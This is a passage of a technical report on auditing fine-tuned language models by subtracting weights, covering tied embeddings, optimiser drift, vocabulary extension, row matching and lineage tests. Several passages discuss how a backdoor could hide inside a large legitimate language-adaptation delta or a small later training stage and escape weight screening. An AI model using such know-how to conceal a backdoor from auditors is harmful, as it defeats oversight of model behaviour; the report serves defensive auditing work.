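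Tying can also vary within a model family. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters have tied embeddings and those with 8 billion or more have untied ones, although they all share a tokenizer. An auditor therefore can't assume that an ordinary embedding delta will look the same on the 8B model as on the 4B.

Changing the shared rows can damage a model even when the developer intends no harm. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, extended the vocabulary of a tied model from Liquid AI. With the body frozen, they trained either the new rows alone or the whole matrix, including the rows copied from the old model. The model scored 43.9 on a programming benchmark when only the new rows were trained and 1.8 when the whole matrix was, though it scored 61.3 on a multiple-choice test of knowledge in both cases. Smith and colleagues think that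 the copied rows changed until they stopped matching the frozen body, but they did not isolate the cause. Two developers with the same purpose could therefore leave very different deltas in the shared rows, depending on whether they froze them.

### Why the output gradients sum to zero, and why Adam breaks the balance

The probabilities add up to 1, and exactly one token is correct, so the gradients of all the output rows cancel:

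$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(p_j-\mathbf 1[j=t]\right)h=(1-1)\,h=0$$

Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so when the gradients of the output rows cancel, the changes to those rows cancel too. The mean output row therefore stays the same, however much individual rows move. If a developer adds tokens and trains the whole output matrix this way, the total change in the shared rows is equal and opposite to the total change in the added rows. Each column of the full delta then sums to zero. The same is true after a pure renumbering, so column sums can't distinguish this kind of training from renumbering.

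Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, show why this balance fails in practice. Most developers train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's change by the typical size of its recent gradients:

$$\Delta U_j=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_j}{\sqrt{\hat v_j}+\epsilon}$$

Here η is the learning rate, *m̂*ⱼ is a running average of the row's gradients and *v̂*ⱼ is a running average of their squares, both computed entry by entry. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. On the first step the fraction is almost exactly 1 or −1 in every entry, whatever the size of the gradient.

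In the next table, a model with three tokens gives "apple" a probability of 0.7, "pie" 0.2 and "tart" 0.1. The correct token is "pie", *h* is (1, 2), and the learning rate is 0.1.

| Token | Gradient | Change under plain gradient descent | Change in Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (0.7, 1.4) | (−0.07, −0.14) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
| pie | (−0.8, −1.6) | (0.08, 0.16) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| tart | (0.1, 0.2) | (−0.01, −0.02) | (−0.1, −0.1) |
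| Sum | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.1, −0.1) |

Adam moves the row for "tart" as far as the row for "apple", although the gradient for "tart" is a seventh of the size. In a real vocabulary, Adam amplifies the updates to thousands of unlikely tokens in this way, and most of their rows move in the same direction, so the mean row moves too.

Adam's boost to small gradients also makes unused rows move enough to matter. A token with a probability of one in a million has a gradient a millionth as long as *h*. At a fine-tuning rate of 0.00002, plain gradient descent would change its row by 2 × 10⁻¹¹ times *h* per step, which is too small to appear in a stored file. Adam can change each entry in the row by up to 0.00002 per step, the same as for a common word. The boost fades only when gradients shrink to about the size of Adam's ε, typically 10⁻⁸.

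Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the effect by training models from scratch. In a model with 125 million parameters trained on 20 billion tokens with Adam, the length of the mean row was 82% of the average row length. This ratio was 2% when they used plain gradient descent with momentum for the embeddings only, and 3% with their own variant of Adam, which uses the same scaling for every token. In a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 210 billion tokens, it was 41% with standard Adam and 14% with the variant. Their derivation covers only the output gradient, although their models are tied. They suggest that the input gradient explains the remaining shift, but they did not test this.

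The mean-row lengths estimated earlier from *Kronecker Embeddings* fit this account. In the three tied models, the mean row was 24 to 67% as long as an ordinary row, compared with 14% in Qwen3-32B and 10% in DeepSeek-V3-Base, which are untied. This is weak evidence, because there are only five models and they differ in many other ways.

An auditor screening weight deltas could mistake a shift common to all rows for a backdoor, because the whole shift lies along one direction. With *d* = 2,500, one full-sized Adam step at a learning rate of 0.00002 moves a row by 0.00002 × √2,500 = 0.001. If all 32,000 rows had norm 1 and moved by that amount in the same direction, the delta would be 0.1% of the base norm before rounding, which is the size of an ordinary fine-tune's delta. Later steps point in different directions and partly cancel, so the drift does not grow in proportion to the number of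 steps.

### Weight decay shrinks rows that no text has touched

Many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. In its usual form with Adam, a weight decay of λ multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, separately from the gradient. An untied embedding row whose token never occurs experiences nothing else. At a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps leave it at

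$$(1-0.00002\times0.1)^{10{,}000}=(1-0.000002)^{10{,}000}\approx0.980$$

of its original length. The row has shrunk by about 2%, and its delta is about −0.02 times the base row. This is 20 times the 0.1% used earlier for an ordinary fine-tune. If nine-tenths of the rows in a multilingual vocabulary go unused, and all rows are equally long, they alone give the embedding matrix a delta of 1.9%.

The only information that delta contains about the training data is which tokens were absent. It is easy to recognise because every unused row keeps its direction and shrinks by the same proportion. The proportion depends on the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so a rate that falls steadily from 0.00002 to zero would give about 1% instead of 2%.

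Three details of the training code can change the result:

- Setting a row's gradient to zero does not fully freeze it, because this form of decay acts without a gradient. Rows that a developer meant to protect can still shrink by 2%.
- Some code adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it. Adam then enlarges the small pull towards zero, and an unused entry of typical size, 0.02, would fall close to zero within a few thousand steps.
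- In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values differ by about 0.4 to 0.8%. If training keeps the weights in this format with ordinary rounding, each step's shrinkage of 0.0002% disappears and the row never moves. If training keeps a 32-bit copy and rounds only when saving, the 2% survives.

An unused row in a tied or output matrix also shrinks, but the output gradient moves it as well. Its delta combines both effects, so the delta's direction and its size relative to the row can differ from those of other unused rows.

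### One matrix under two names

PyTorch represents tied embeddings as one matrix in memory with two names, but safetensors, a widely used file format for weights, doesn't allow two names to share a matrix. Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* explains that the saving function keeps the matrix under one name and drops the other, so a program that looks for both names in the file will find one missing. The matching loading function restores the link. In *Are there two identical embedding tensors, even though embeddings are shared?*, graefics noticed that a loaded SmolLM model listed an embedding matrix and an identical output matrix, while the summary of the stored file showed no output matrix.

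The missing name can also be the embedding matrix's. In *Update safetensors to have embedding layer*, a contributor reported that the file for MobileLLM-125M had no embedding layer and offered a newly saved file.

A developer can untie a model by copying the shared matrix and training the two copies separately. If *W* is the tied base matrix and *E*′ and *U*′ are the derivative's two matrices, both have the same counterpart:

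$$\Delta E=E'-W,\qquad \Delta U=U'-W$$

Before any training, both copies equal *W*, so both deltas are zero. A script that pairs matrices by name finds a match for only one copy in the base file. If it skips the unmatched copy, it misses everything that training did to that copy. If it treats the missing base matrix as zeros, it reports a change of 100% of the matrix's norm even when no weight has changed. Pairing both copies with *W* avoids both errors.

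The opposite mistake happens when both models have tied embeddings and a script loads the models before subtracting their weights. The shared matrix appears under two names in each model, so the script counts the same delta twice. If the vocabulary delta has norm 3 and the body delta has norm 4, the true total norm is 5, but the script reports √(9 + 9 + 16), or about 5.8.

A script that identifies matrices by shape can also subtract an embedding matrix from an output matrix, since the two normally have the same dimensions. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* reports an average cosine of 0.012 between a token's embedding and output rows in an untied OLMo-1B, so the two rows are practically unrelated. If they had equal norms, the false delta would be about 141%, the same as for a random renumbering.

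Some files store different embedding and output matrices for a model that should use one matrix for both. sgugger, in *Fix weights by putting the right value in `lm_head.weight`*, attributed one such case to a probable bug in the script that had converted the models. The stored output matrix was wrong, but this was harmless while the loading software replaced it with the embedding matrix. After a change in when the software tied the two, it could use the wrong one, and the model stopped generating properly. An auditor who subtracts the matrix that the software discards may report differences in weights the model never uses. Worse, the same file can produce different models under different versions of the software.

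The configuration file's setting is therefore not enough to show that a model's embeddings are tied. NVIDIA's *tied weights* documentation describes a more direct test, which checks whether the loaded input and output embedding matrices share the same memory. An auditor can run this test on the base and fine-tuned models, count each shared matrix once, and separately check whether the weights file contains a second, conflicting copy.

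### More embedding rows than output rows

The embedding and output matrices of an untied model can also have different numbers of rows. Llama 3.2 Vision, Meta's model for images and text, uses a special token to mark where an image belongs in the text. The model has to read this token but never predict it, so the embedding layer has an extra token that the output layer lacks, according to Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation. Developers who train the model must exclude the image token from the prediction targets.

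harshil-shah, in *Vocab size vs. LM head size mismatch*, ran into the difference when training failed. The tokenizer had 128,257 entries, but the output matrix had 128,256 rows, and it still had 128,256 after a call to the usual resizing function. Since IDs start at zero, the image token has ID 128,256, one beyond the last output row. Another user gave 128,257 as the size of both the tokenizer and the embedding matrix, and reported that a fine-tuning tool had stopped because the two matrices had different heights. That tool compared the two matrices row by row to find untrained tokens, and a screen that combines evidence from both would fail in the same way.

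Llama 3.2 Vision combines the Llama 3.1 text model with a separately trained component that handles images. An auditor who uses Llama 3.1 as the base can subtract the output matrices directly, but not the embedding matrices, because the vision model's embedding matrix has an added row for the image token. Cutting the taller matrix to match the shorter one would allow the subtraction, but would also remove the image token from the comparison without warning.

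The documentation also gives code for adding the missing output row if text generation fails without it. Two derivatives of Llama 3.2 Vision can therefore have output matrices with different numbers of rows, even if their tokenizers are identical and neither developer added a token. Because neither the tokenizer nor the other matrix determines how many rows a matrix has, an auditor has to read each matrix's row count from the file and match its rows separately.

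## Training after a vocabulary change

The delta that remains after row matching comes from training. Extending a vocabulary usually requires a lot of training, because the new tokens change the transformer body's input even when the text stays the same.

### One word before and after

Most tokenizers start from single bytes or characters and apply an ordered list of merges. *Vocabulary Customization for Efficient Domain-Specific LLM Deployment* (Herold, Kozielski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one merge joins "t" and "h" into "th", and a later one joins "th" and "e" into "the". To add a token, a developer adds an ID and a merge that produces the token. *Vocabulary expansion through optimal initialization* (Linder, 2025) uses the example of "numpy", a Python library. The old tokenizer splits the name into "num" and "py", and a new merge joins the two pieces.

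After "import", a base model might give "num" a probability of 0.6 and then "py" a probability of 0.9, so it writes "numpy" with probability 0.54. When it reads "numpy", two vectors enter the body at two positions, and attention in the early layers carries information about "num" to the position of "py". After the vocabulary gains "numpy" as a single token, one vector enters at one position and has to supply the information that the early layers used to combine from two. All the later text also moves one position earlier.

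On the output side, the model now has to produce "numpy" in one step after "import". The row for "num" still gets nearly its old score there, so a model that hasn't been trained since the vocabulary change will mostly keep writing "num" and then "py". *Facilitating Large Language Model Russian Adaptation with Learned Embedding Propagation* (Tikhomirov and Chernyshev, 2024) describes this behavior and gives it as a reason for further training. Linder initializes the new output row as a copy of the row for "num", which makes sense because the model already predicts "num" at that point.

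Training on the new splits also changes the old rows. The correct token after "import" is now "numpy", so the output row for "num" moves away from a hidden vector that it used to move towards. Its embedding row gets a direct training signal only from other words whose splits still include "num". An auditor who matches rows by token will therefore find a real delta for "num", although the developer has only taught the model to use one token for "numpy".

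In a language extension this happens to thousands of fragments at once. Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026), in *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, added 30,000 tokens for Amharic and Tigrinya, which cut the average Tigrinya word from 3.13 tokens to 1.69. Many of the fragments that used to spell Tigrinya words therefore become rare.

Models learn to use the new splits. Herold and colleagues at eBay added 30,000 e-commerce tokens to a version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it for 10,000 steps. The model then preferred the new split to the old one in about 98% of cases (95% in texts shorter than 15 words). Its benchmark scores hardly changed.

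The position of the new merges in the list also matters. Herold and colleagues put theirs at the end, which guarantees that no text needs more tokens than before. An earlier method put them at the beginning, and ordinary Wikipedia articles then needed more tokens as the vocabulary grew. With that method, even English text may split differently, so training can affect the rows of English fragments unrelated to the new domain.

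### Training only the new rows

Developers have used several training methods to make new tokens work with a model's existing layers. Chinese-LLaMA (2023), an early adaptation of Meta's Llama, combined the original vocabulary with that of a separately trained Chinese tokenizer and continued pretraining on Chinese text. EEVE-Korean (2024) also took its new tokens from a separate tokenizer, but unfroze the model gradually over seven stages. More recent projects often begin by training only the added embedding rows.

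If the body and the shared rows really stay fixed, the model behaves exactly like its base on text that contains only old tokens, except that the new tokens take a share of the probability. Any new harmful behaviour must therefore involve an added token, either in the input or in the model's own output. This leaves an auditor little to investigate in a model with three added chat markers, but a great deal in one with 30,000 added Hindi tokens, since almost any Hindi sentence contains some of them.

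The conclusion depends on exact equality, and a developer can fail to freeze rows without noticing. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes Evon, which adds 32,000 tokens for Indian languages to NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. The developers first tried to freeze the inherited rows by setting their gradients to zero, but weight decay still moved those rows by about 4% over 8,000 steps. This is a measured case of the shrinkage calculated in the previous section. A weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate falling steadily from their peak of 0.0001 to zero would give almost the same figure.

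The model scored 79.0% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, before the extension and 71.5% once the new rows had their starting values. In the run with the leak, the score fell to 34.0%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Raj and colleagues attribute the drop to the drift, but drift may not fully explain it, because pure decay doesn't change a row's direction. They fixed the leak by saving the inherited rows before each step and restoring them afterwards, and added a check that the rows stayed identical bit for bit. An auditor can run the same check on any derivative whose developer claims to have trained only the new rows.

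### The expansion of LFM2-8B-A1B

The fullest account of a vocabulary extension in several stages, published by Smith and colleagues in July 2026, concerns Liquid AI's LFM2-8B-A1B. The model has 8.3 billion parameters, uses 1.5 billion of them for each token, and is designed to run on phones and laptops. Its original vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens worked well for English, code and seven other languages, but split Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese text into many small pieces.

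The researchers kept the old merges and continued merging on multilingual text until the vocabulary reached about 128,000 tokens. Of the 64,400 old tokens in use, 63,151 remained single tokens, all with new IDs. Each of the other 61,866 tokens in the new vocabulary splits into two to 64 old tokens. The same text now takes 4.0 times fewer tokens in Thai, 2.6 times fewer in Vietnamese and 2.4 times fewer in Hindi, while the number for English is almost unchanged.

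The model's embeddings are tied, so there was only one vocabulary matrix to fill. Surviving tokens kept their old rows, and each new token started at the average of its pieces. Training then went through these steps:

| Step | Weights trained | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | New rows only | 600 billion tokens, mostly in languages the old tokenizer split badly |
| Stage 2 | All | 400 billion tokens, balanced across languages |
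| Mid-training | All | 2.4 trillion tokens of higher quality, with longer documents |

Post-training, which prepares the model for conversation and other tasks, came last. In Stage 1, the copied rows stayed frozen along with the body to avoid the damage described in the previous section.

The next table gives results at each point. The language rows show accuracy on Global-MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

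| Test | Before | New vocabulary, no training | After Stage 1 | After Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of eight benchmarks | 44.7 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| English | 62.3 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Arabic | 51.4 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |

The Arabic results show how much the body depends on familiar splits. The model had supported Arabic well, and neither the body nor the surviving rows had changed, but accuracy fell by 18.5 points when the new vocabulary split Arabic text differently. Training the new rows recovered nearly all of that loss. Hindi and Vietnamese made their largest gains only when the body was trained too. Smith and colleagues caution that the improvement over the original model may come from the 400 billion extra training tokens rather than the new vocabulary.

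The choice of text in Stage 2 mattered as much as the freezing in Stage 1. When trained on mostly English text, the model scored 27.0 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems in English, compared with 61.8 for the balanced mixture and 49.2 before the expansion. Its score on an English multiple-choice knowledge test did not drop. A weight delta would show a retrained body in both versions, but its size would not necessarily indicate which one works.

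An outside auditor could not isolate the effect of the expansion, because Liquid AI had released a base model trained on 12 trillion tokens but started the expansion from an internal version trained on 35 trillion. By the end of mid-training, the body had trained on 25.8 trillion more tokens than the public base, and less than 2% of those came from Stage 2. Subtracting the public base from the final model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, therefore mostly measures ordinary pretraining. The difference does not show that the developers ever froze the copied rows, because every later stage changed them.

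### Training everything at once

Teklehaymanot and colleagues updated all the weights from the start of training. Their base model was XLM-R, an older multilingual model that fills in hidden words instead of writing text. They set each of the 30,000 new embedding rows to the mean of the existing rows, then trained the model for up to 60 passes over about 265,000 lines of Amharic and Tigrinya.

They tested how much of this training was necessary by having four versions of the model label names in Tigrinya text. The figures are accuracy on words that the new tokenizer handles better than the old one:

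| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original XLM-R | 94.57% |
| New tokens with random starting rows | 87.04% |
| New tokens starting at the mean | 87.63% |
| New tokens starting at the mean, then continued pretraining | 95.66% |

Every version also received ordinary training on the labelling task, but this was not enough to repair the damage from the new splits. Continued pretraining did repair it, but the comparison can't separate adaptation to the new tokens from the benefit of more Tigrinya text, because no version of the original XLM-R was trained on the same extra text.

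The finished model was worse at answering questions. On an Amharic test, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 41.5% to 32.6%, and on a small Tigrinya test it fell from 13.4% to 2.4%. Teklehaymanot and colleagues did not find out why. A derivative can therefore have changed weights throughout and lose abilities its base had without anyone intending harm.

### Russian embeddings in a borrowed body

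Tikhomirov and Chernyshev developed Learned Embedding Propagation to avoid retraining a chat model in Russian. Companies often publish a foundation model and its chat version, but not the conversations used to train the chat version. The method trains new embedding and output matrices on Russian text while keeping the foundation model's body frozen. It then transfers these matrices into the chat version without changing that model's body.

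The simplest variant just swaps the matrices. The others first multiply the Russian matrices by a correction matrix. To find it for the embeddings, one variant takes the tokens that the old and new vocabularies share and looks for the matrix *D* that best turns the foundation model's rows into the chat model's:

$$E_{\text{foundation}}\,D\approx E_{\text{chat}}$$

Another variant, which generally did best, first rebuilds both models' matrices for the new vocabulary by averaging old pieces, then fits *D* between the results. The output matrices get their own correction in the same way.

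The researchers extended the vocabulary of OpenChat 3.5, a chat model built on Mistral-7B, from 32,000 to 55,328 tokens. The transferred model scored 0.609 on their Russian-focused benchmark, compared with 0.607 for the original. The best transfer into Llama 3's chat version scored 0.598, compared with 0.610 for the original. After further training on Russian instructions and copying exercises, the best transferred versions of OpenChat and Llama 3 scored 0.632 and 0.618. The original chat models scored 0.615 and 0.616 after the same training, so the new vocabulary brought a clear gain only for OpenChat.

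What an auditor finds in such a model depends on the choice of base. Before any further training, the body delta is exactly zero relative to the chat model. Relative to the foundation model, it equals everything that OpenChat's developers did to the body. In the vocabulary matrices, neither choice gives a simple answer. Let *e* be a shared token's row in the foundation model, *e* + *c* its row in the chat model, and *e* + *r* its row after Russian training. With a direct swap, the delta relative to the chat model is

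$$(e+r)-(e+c)=r-c$$

The subtraction therefore mixes the Russian training with a reversal of the chat training. Row matching can't separate the two, but an auditor who has both public models can compute *c* and add it back.

### Adapters that contain whole matrices

Some developers publish only what they changed, as an adapter to be combined with the base model. In low-rank adaptation, the LoRA method mentioned earlier, training leaves a body matrix *W* fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is the delta:

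$$\Delta W=BA$$

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, so the delta has at most *r* nonzero singular values. This method doesn't handle new tokens well, because they need rows that the base matrix lacks. The software can therefore save full copies of chosen matrices in the same file.

Tikhomirov and Chernyshev did this in a further experiment, where they trained the transferred models on answers from the original chat model. They used adapters with *r* = 8 in the first and last layers, and saved the embedding and output matrices whole. In their extended Llama 3 model, each of those two matrices has 174,816 rows of 4,096 numbers, and together they hold 1.43 billion numbers. If the adapter covers every attention and MLP matrix in its two layers, the low-rank part has about 1.3 million numbers. The vocabulary matrices would then make up more than 99.9% of the saved adapter.

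Screening only the low-rank factors would miss nearly all of it. Treating everything in the file as a delta would also be wrong, because the saved matrices are replacements. The auditor has to match their rows with the base's and subtract the base values before interpreting them.

In the body, such an adapter changes the weights in only a few directions, and the delta is exactly zero in every layer between the first and the last. The change is this narrow because of the developer's choice of rank, *r*, though an auditor might expect a backdoor to look similar. Several of the backdoored models that Zhong and Raghunathan tested also used LoRA, so a low-rank delta is compatible with either ordinary fine-tuning or a backdoor.

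### Where language training changes the body

Searches found no published layer-by-layer deltas for a model with an extended vocabulary, so an auditor has to infer the likely pattern from models that learned a language or a task in other ways.

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, come closest. They trained a Qwen model on 200,000 Tibetan texts and then on 50,000 instruction and translation examples. They added no tokens because the tokenizer already covered Tibetan script. Across 435 parts of the model, the delta after the first stage had a mean norm of 2.29 and a maximum of 28.6. The embedding and output matrices changed most, followed by the MLP matrices in layers 21 to 23.

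These are raw norms, which tend to be larger for larger matrices. If every entry changes by the same amount, the norm of the change is about 3.2 times as large for a matrix with ten times as many entries. The paper also says the training used Qwen2.5-3B but the analysis of layers used Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B has tied embeddings, so if the changes were measured on that model, the two largest are the same matrix counted twice.

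Other measurements differ on which layers change most. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on several languages changed most in its bottom and top layers, while a version trained on safety data changed most in the middle. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of OLMo2-13B hardly changed the early layers and that the change grew steadily after the midpoint.

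The type of matrix that changes most also varies. *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in layer 24 of a model fine-tuned on Japanese, the measure of change was 0.94 for attention's value matrix and below 0.02 for each of the three MLP matrices. Chen and colleagues, however, found MLP matrices near the top of their list.

After a vocabulary is extended, the most likely pattern is a large change in the first and last layers of the body. The early layers have fewer words to assemble from fragments, and the last layers have to predict whole words where they used to predict a first piece. This is an inference from how the tokens work, supported by one measurement on multilingual training, so an auditor shouldn't treat a different pattern as suspicious.

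The training text also affects how far the weights move. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) tracked the distance between Llama 2 7B and versions of it being adapted to another language. When the training text contained no English, the weights moved rapidly away from the base during the first 1,000 steps. Including English reduced the shift, and LoRA reduced it further.

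The next table compares the recipes only on the shared rows and the body, because every recipe trains the added rows. Entries marked "recipe" follow from which weights the developer trains, and entries marked "measured" are published results.

| What the developer trains | Delta in shared rows | Delta in the body |
|---|---|---|
| New rows only | Zero (recipe); about 4% when weight decay leaked in Evon (measured) | Zero (recipe) |
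| All vocabulary rows | Nonzero (recipe) | Zero (recipe) |
| New rows first, all weights later | Nonzero, with no sign of the earlier freezing (recipe) | Nonzero (recipe) |
| All weights from the start | Nonzero (recipe); vocabulary matrices changed most in Tibetan training without new tokens (measured) | Nonzero (recipe); MLP matrices in layers 21 to 23 changed next most in the same model (measured) |
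| Low-rank adapters and whole vocabulary matrices | Nonzero, with no limit on rank (recipe) | Rank at most *r*, and zero where there is no adapter (recipe); smaller than full training with LoRA on Llama 2 7B (measured) |

The zeros are the most useful entries because an auditor can test them exactly. If a developer says it trained only the vocabulary matrices, a single changed weight in the body contradicts the claim, unless a change of number format explains it. The nonzero entries can't be tested this way, because no published measurement gives the size of the delta that a legitimate extension should leave in a given layer.

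### A large delta with a harmless explanation

The Tibetan figures show how easily language training can hide a later change. The second stage, which taught the model to follow instructions and translate, moved its weights by a mean norm of 0.358, less than a sixth of the first stage's 2.29. The mean delta from the base rose by only about 2%, to 2.33. A backdoor added in a second stage of that size would have left the total much the same. An auditor who had the model from between the two stages could subtract its weights from the final ones to isolate the later training, but developers often publish only the last version.

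An auditor who checks only the middle layers, which safety training changed most in one study, could miss traces of triggers. Khilar's scan found such traces in layers 0 to 8, where a language extension probably also leaves large changes.

Training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. After its language training, Evon went through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and science. The share of questions about Indian-language passages that it answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, because the rewards did not require an answer in the language of the question. Raj and colleagues found this by running the model. The weight delta contains this change, along with the new vocabulary and everything else the model learned, but an auditor can't tell from the delta's size that the model now answers in the wrong language.

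A large body delta in a correctly matched comparison may therefore come from a backdoor, a legitimate language adaptation, or both. Comparing the model with Khilar's harmless fine-tunes can't distinguish these cases, since almost any model that had learned Tibetan would look abnormal beside them.

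## Matching tokens before subtracting, and calibrating what remains

To judge a fine-tuned model fairly, an auditor has to match its embedding rows to the right base rows, then compare the remaining weight differences with those of harmless models that went through a similar vocabulary change. Finding suitable harmless models takes far more work than matching the rows, which mostly requires careful programming.

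### The matching procedure

The procedure needs the weights, tokenizer files and configurations of both models, but runs neither model.

1. Read both tokenizers, including any separate list of added tokens, and both configurations. Take the number of rows in each vocabulary matrix from the weights file.
2. Write every token in a common form, which consists of its kind (ordinary text, raw byte or control marker) and the exact bytes it stands for.
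3. Pair tokens that have the same common form. If two tokens in one model share a form, set both aside for inspection.
4. Sort the rows of each vocabulary matrix into shared, added, removed and padding rows.
5. Subtract only the shared rows.
6. Report the added, removed and padding rows separately, with their number and lengths. Record their deltas as missing, never as zero.
7. Subtract the matrices of the transformer body by name, as usual.

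If token *k* has the ID *b*(*k*) in the base and *d*(*k*) in the derivative, and *S* is the set of shared tokens, step 5 computes

$$\Delta E_k=E'_{d(k)}-E_{b(k)}\qquad\text{for } k\in S$$

The output matrix gets the same treatment with its own row count, and a tied matrix counts once. The auditor should also report how much of the base matrix the comparison covers, for example as the shared rows' part of its squared norm:

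$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{k\in S}\lVert E_{b(k)}\rVert^2}{\lVert E\rVert^2}$$

In the following example, the base and the derivative each have five tokens and six rows. The developer removed "emu", added "yak" at the front, and trained the row for "fish". The developer also converted the tokenizer to another file format, which changed the spelling of " dog" (with a leading space) from "Ġdog" to "▁dog".

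| Token | Base row | Derivative row | Group | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0: (1, 0) | 1: (1, 0) | shared | (0, 0) |
| " dog" | 1: (0, 1) | 2: (0, 1) | shared | (0, 0) |
| fish | 2: (1, 1) | 3: (1.03, 1.04) | shared | (0.03, 0.04) |
| bird | 3: (2, 0) | 4: (2, 0) | shared | (0, 0) |
| emu | 4: (0, 2) | none | removed | missing |
| yak | none | 0: (2, 1) | added | missing |
| no token | 5: (0.1, 0.1) | 5: (0.1, 0.1) | padding | missing |

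Subtracting by row number gives a delta of norm 3.88, or 112% of the base matrix's norm. After matching tokens, the delta has norm 0.05, or 1.8% of the norm of the shared base rows, and all of it comes from the token "fish". Coverage is 67%. The report also lists an added row of length 2.24, a removed row of length 2 and one padding row in each model.

If the program had entered zero as the delta for "yak", the auditor would have read a new row as an unchanged one. In a large extension, such zeros would also pull every average toward zero. The Pythia model with Gemma's vocabulary, described earlier, has about 16,000 shared rows among 256,000, so entering zeros for the rest would shrink the average row delta to a sixteenth of the average over the shared rows.

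### When the same string is not the same token

The procedure assumes that tokens with the same common form have the same function in both models. Whitespace is the easiest part to get wrong. GPT-2's tokenizer writes a leading space as "Ġ", while the SentencePiece library writes it as "▁". A program that compares the raw strings would list " dog" as both added and removed, and would never subtract its row. Stripping the marker would also be a mistake, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for "dog" and " dog", with different rows. The program should convert both markers to an actual space.

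Converting every token to readable text can also give many different tokens the same form. A Thai letter takes up three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, and some tokens contain only one or two of them. Decoders display such fragments as the same replacement character. Comparing bytes distinguishes these tokens, but it can't separate Llama 2's ordinary token for the letter "A" from its fallback token for the raw byte that encodes "A", so the common form also includes the token's kind.

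Changed merge rules are harder to handle, because a token's string, ID and row can all stay the same while the token appears in different text. In the earlier example, "num" lost most of its occurrences once "numpy" became a single token. An auditor can detect this by splitting the same sample of text with both tokenizers and counting how often each shared token occurs. If "num" appears 1,000 times with the base tokenizer and 100 times with the derivative's, that drop can explain a large delta in its row. The counts don't prove that the delta is harmless, but the auditor can use them to choose which rows to compare with those of other extended models.

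A control marker's function depends on training and configuration as much as on its name. Some vocabularies contain reserved markers with placeholder names, and a developer can train one to mark the start of a tool call without renaming it. Matching by name then pairs the trained row with the base model's unused row, and the resulting delta is large but harmless. If the developer renames the marker, matching lists one token as removed and another as added, even if training started from the old row. Control markers are usually few, so an auditor can check each one against the configuration and the conversation template, and compare any renamed marker with the base row at the same ID.

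### Evidence from the embeddings of shared tokens

Lineage tests, which check whether one model descends from another, provide some evidence about how well the rows of shared tokens correspond. Zhang and Goldstein (2026), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare two models' embeddings without running the models. Their method allows for the possibility that someone has disguised a copy by rotating all its internal vectors and adjusting the other matrices to compensate. If *U* is the rotation and *N* is the change from later training, the two embedding matrices satisfy

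$$E'=EU^{\top}+N$$

When the tokenizers differ, the method keeps only the rows for the set *C* of shared tokens. It then looks for the orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) that best maps the base's rows onto the derivative's:

$$\tilde U=\mathrm{Ortho}\!\left(E'[C]^{\top}E[C]\right),\qquad \mathrm{Ortho}(A)=A\,(A^{\top}A)^{-1/2}$$

If the derivative kept the base's coordinates, this matrix is close to the identity. If someone shuffled the coordinates, it is close to a permutation matrix *P*. The program searches for the permutation that gives the best agreement *c*, which is *d* for a perfect match between vectors of *d* numbers. It then estimates an upper limit on the chance that unrelated models would agree so well:

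$$c=\max_P \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(P\tilde U^{\top}\right),\qquad p\lesssim d!\;e^{-c^2/2}$$

The factor *d*! corrects for having chosen the best of *d*! permutations. For the four shared tokens in the example above, the best rotation is less than a tenth of a degree and *c* is almost exactly 2. With *d* = 2, however, the upper limit on *p* is 0.27, so even a perfect match would not be statistically significant. With 896 coordinates, a perfect match gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁷²⁰⁰⁰.

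Zhang and Goldstein tested a changed tokenizer on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced the model's embeddings with a matrix of zeros that had a row for each token of the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. They kept all the other weights, then trained the whole model on up to 12 billion tokens of web text. The table compares the new matrix with the original at four points.

| Training tokens | Agreement *c* (maximum 896) | Limit on *p* | Coordinates matched correctly |
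|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The earliest result, 110 correct coordinates out of 896, was not significant because the formula's limit on *p* falls below 1 only when *c* exceeds about 102. But a random permutation would put only about one coordinate in the right place on average, so 110 suggests that the new rows had already begun to resemble the old.

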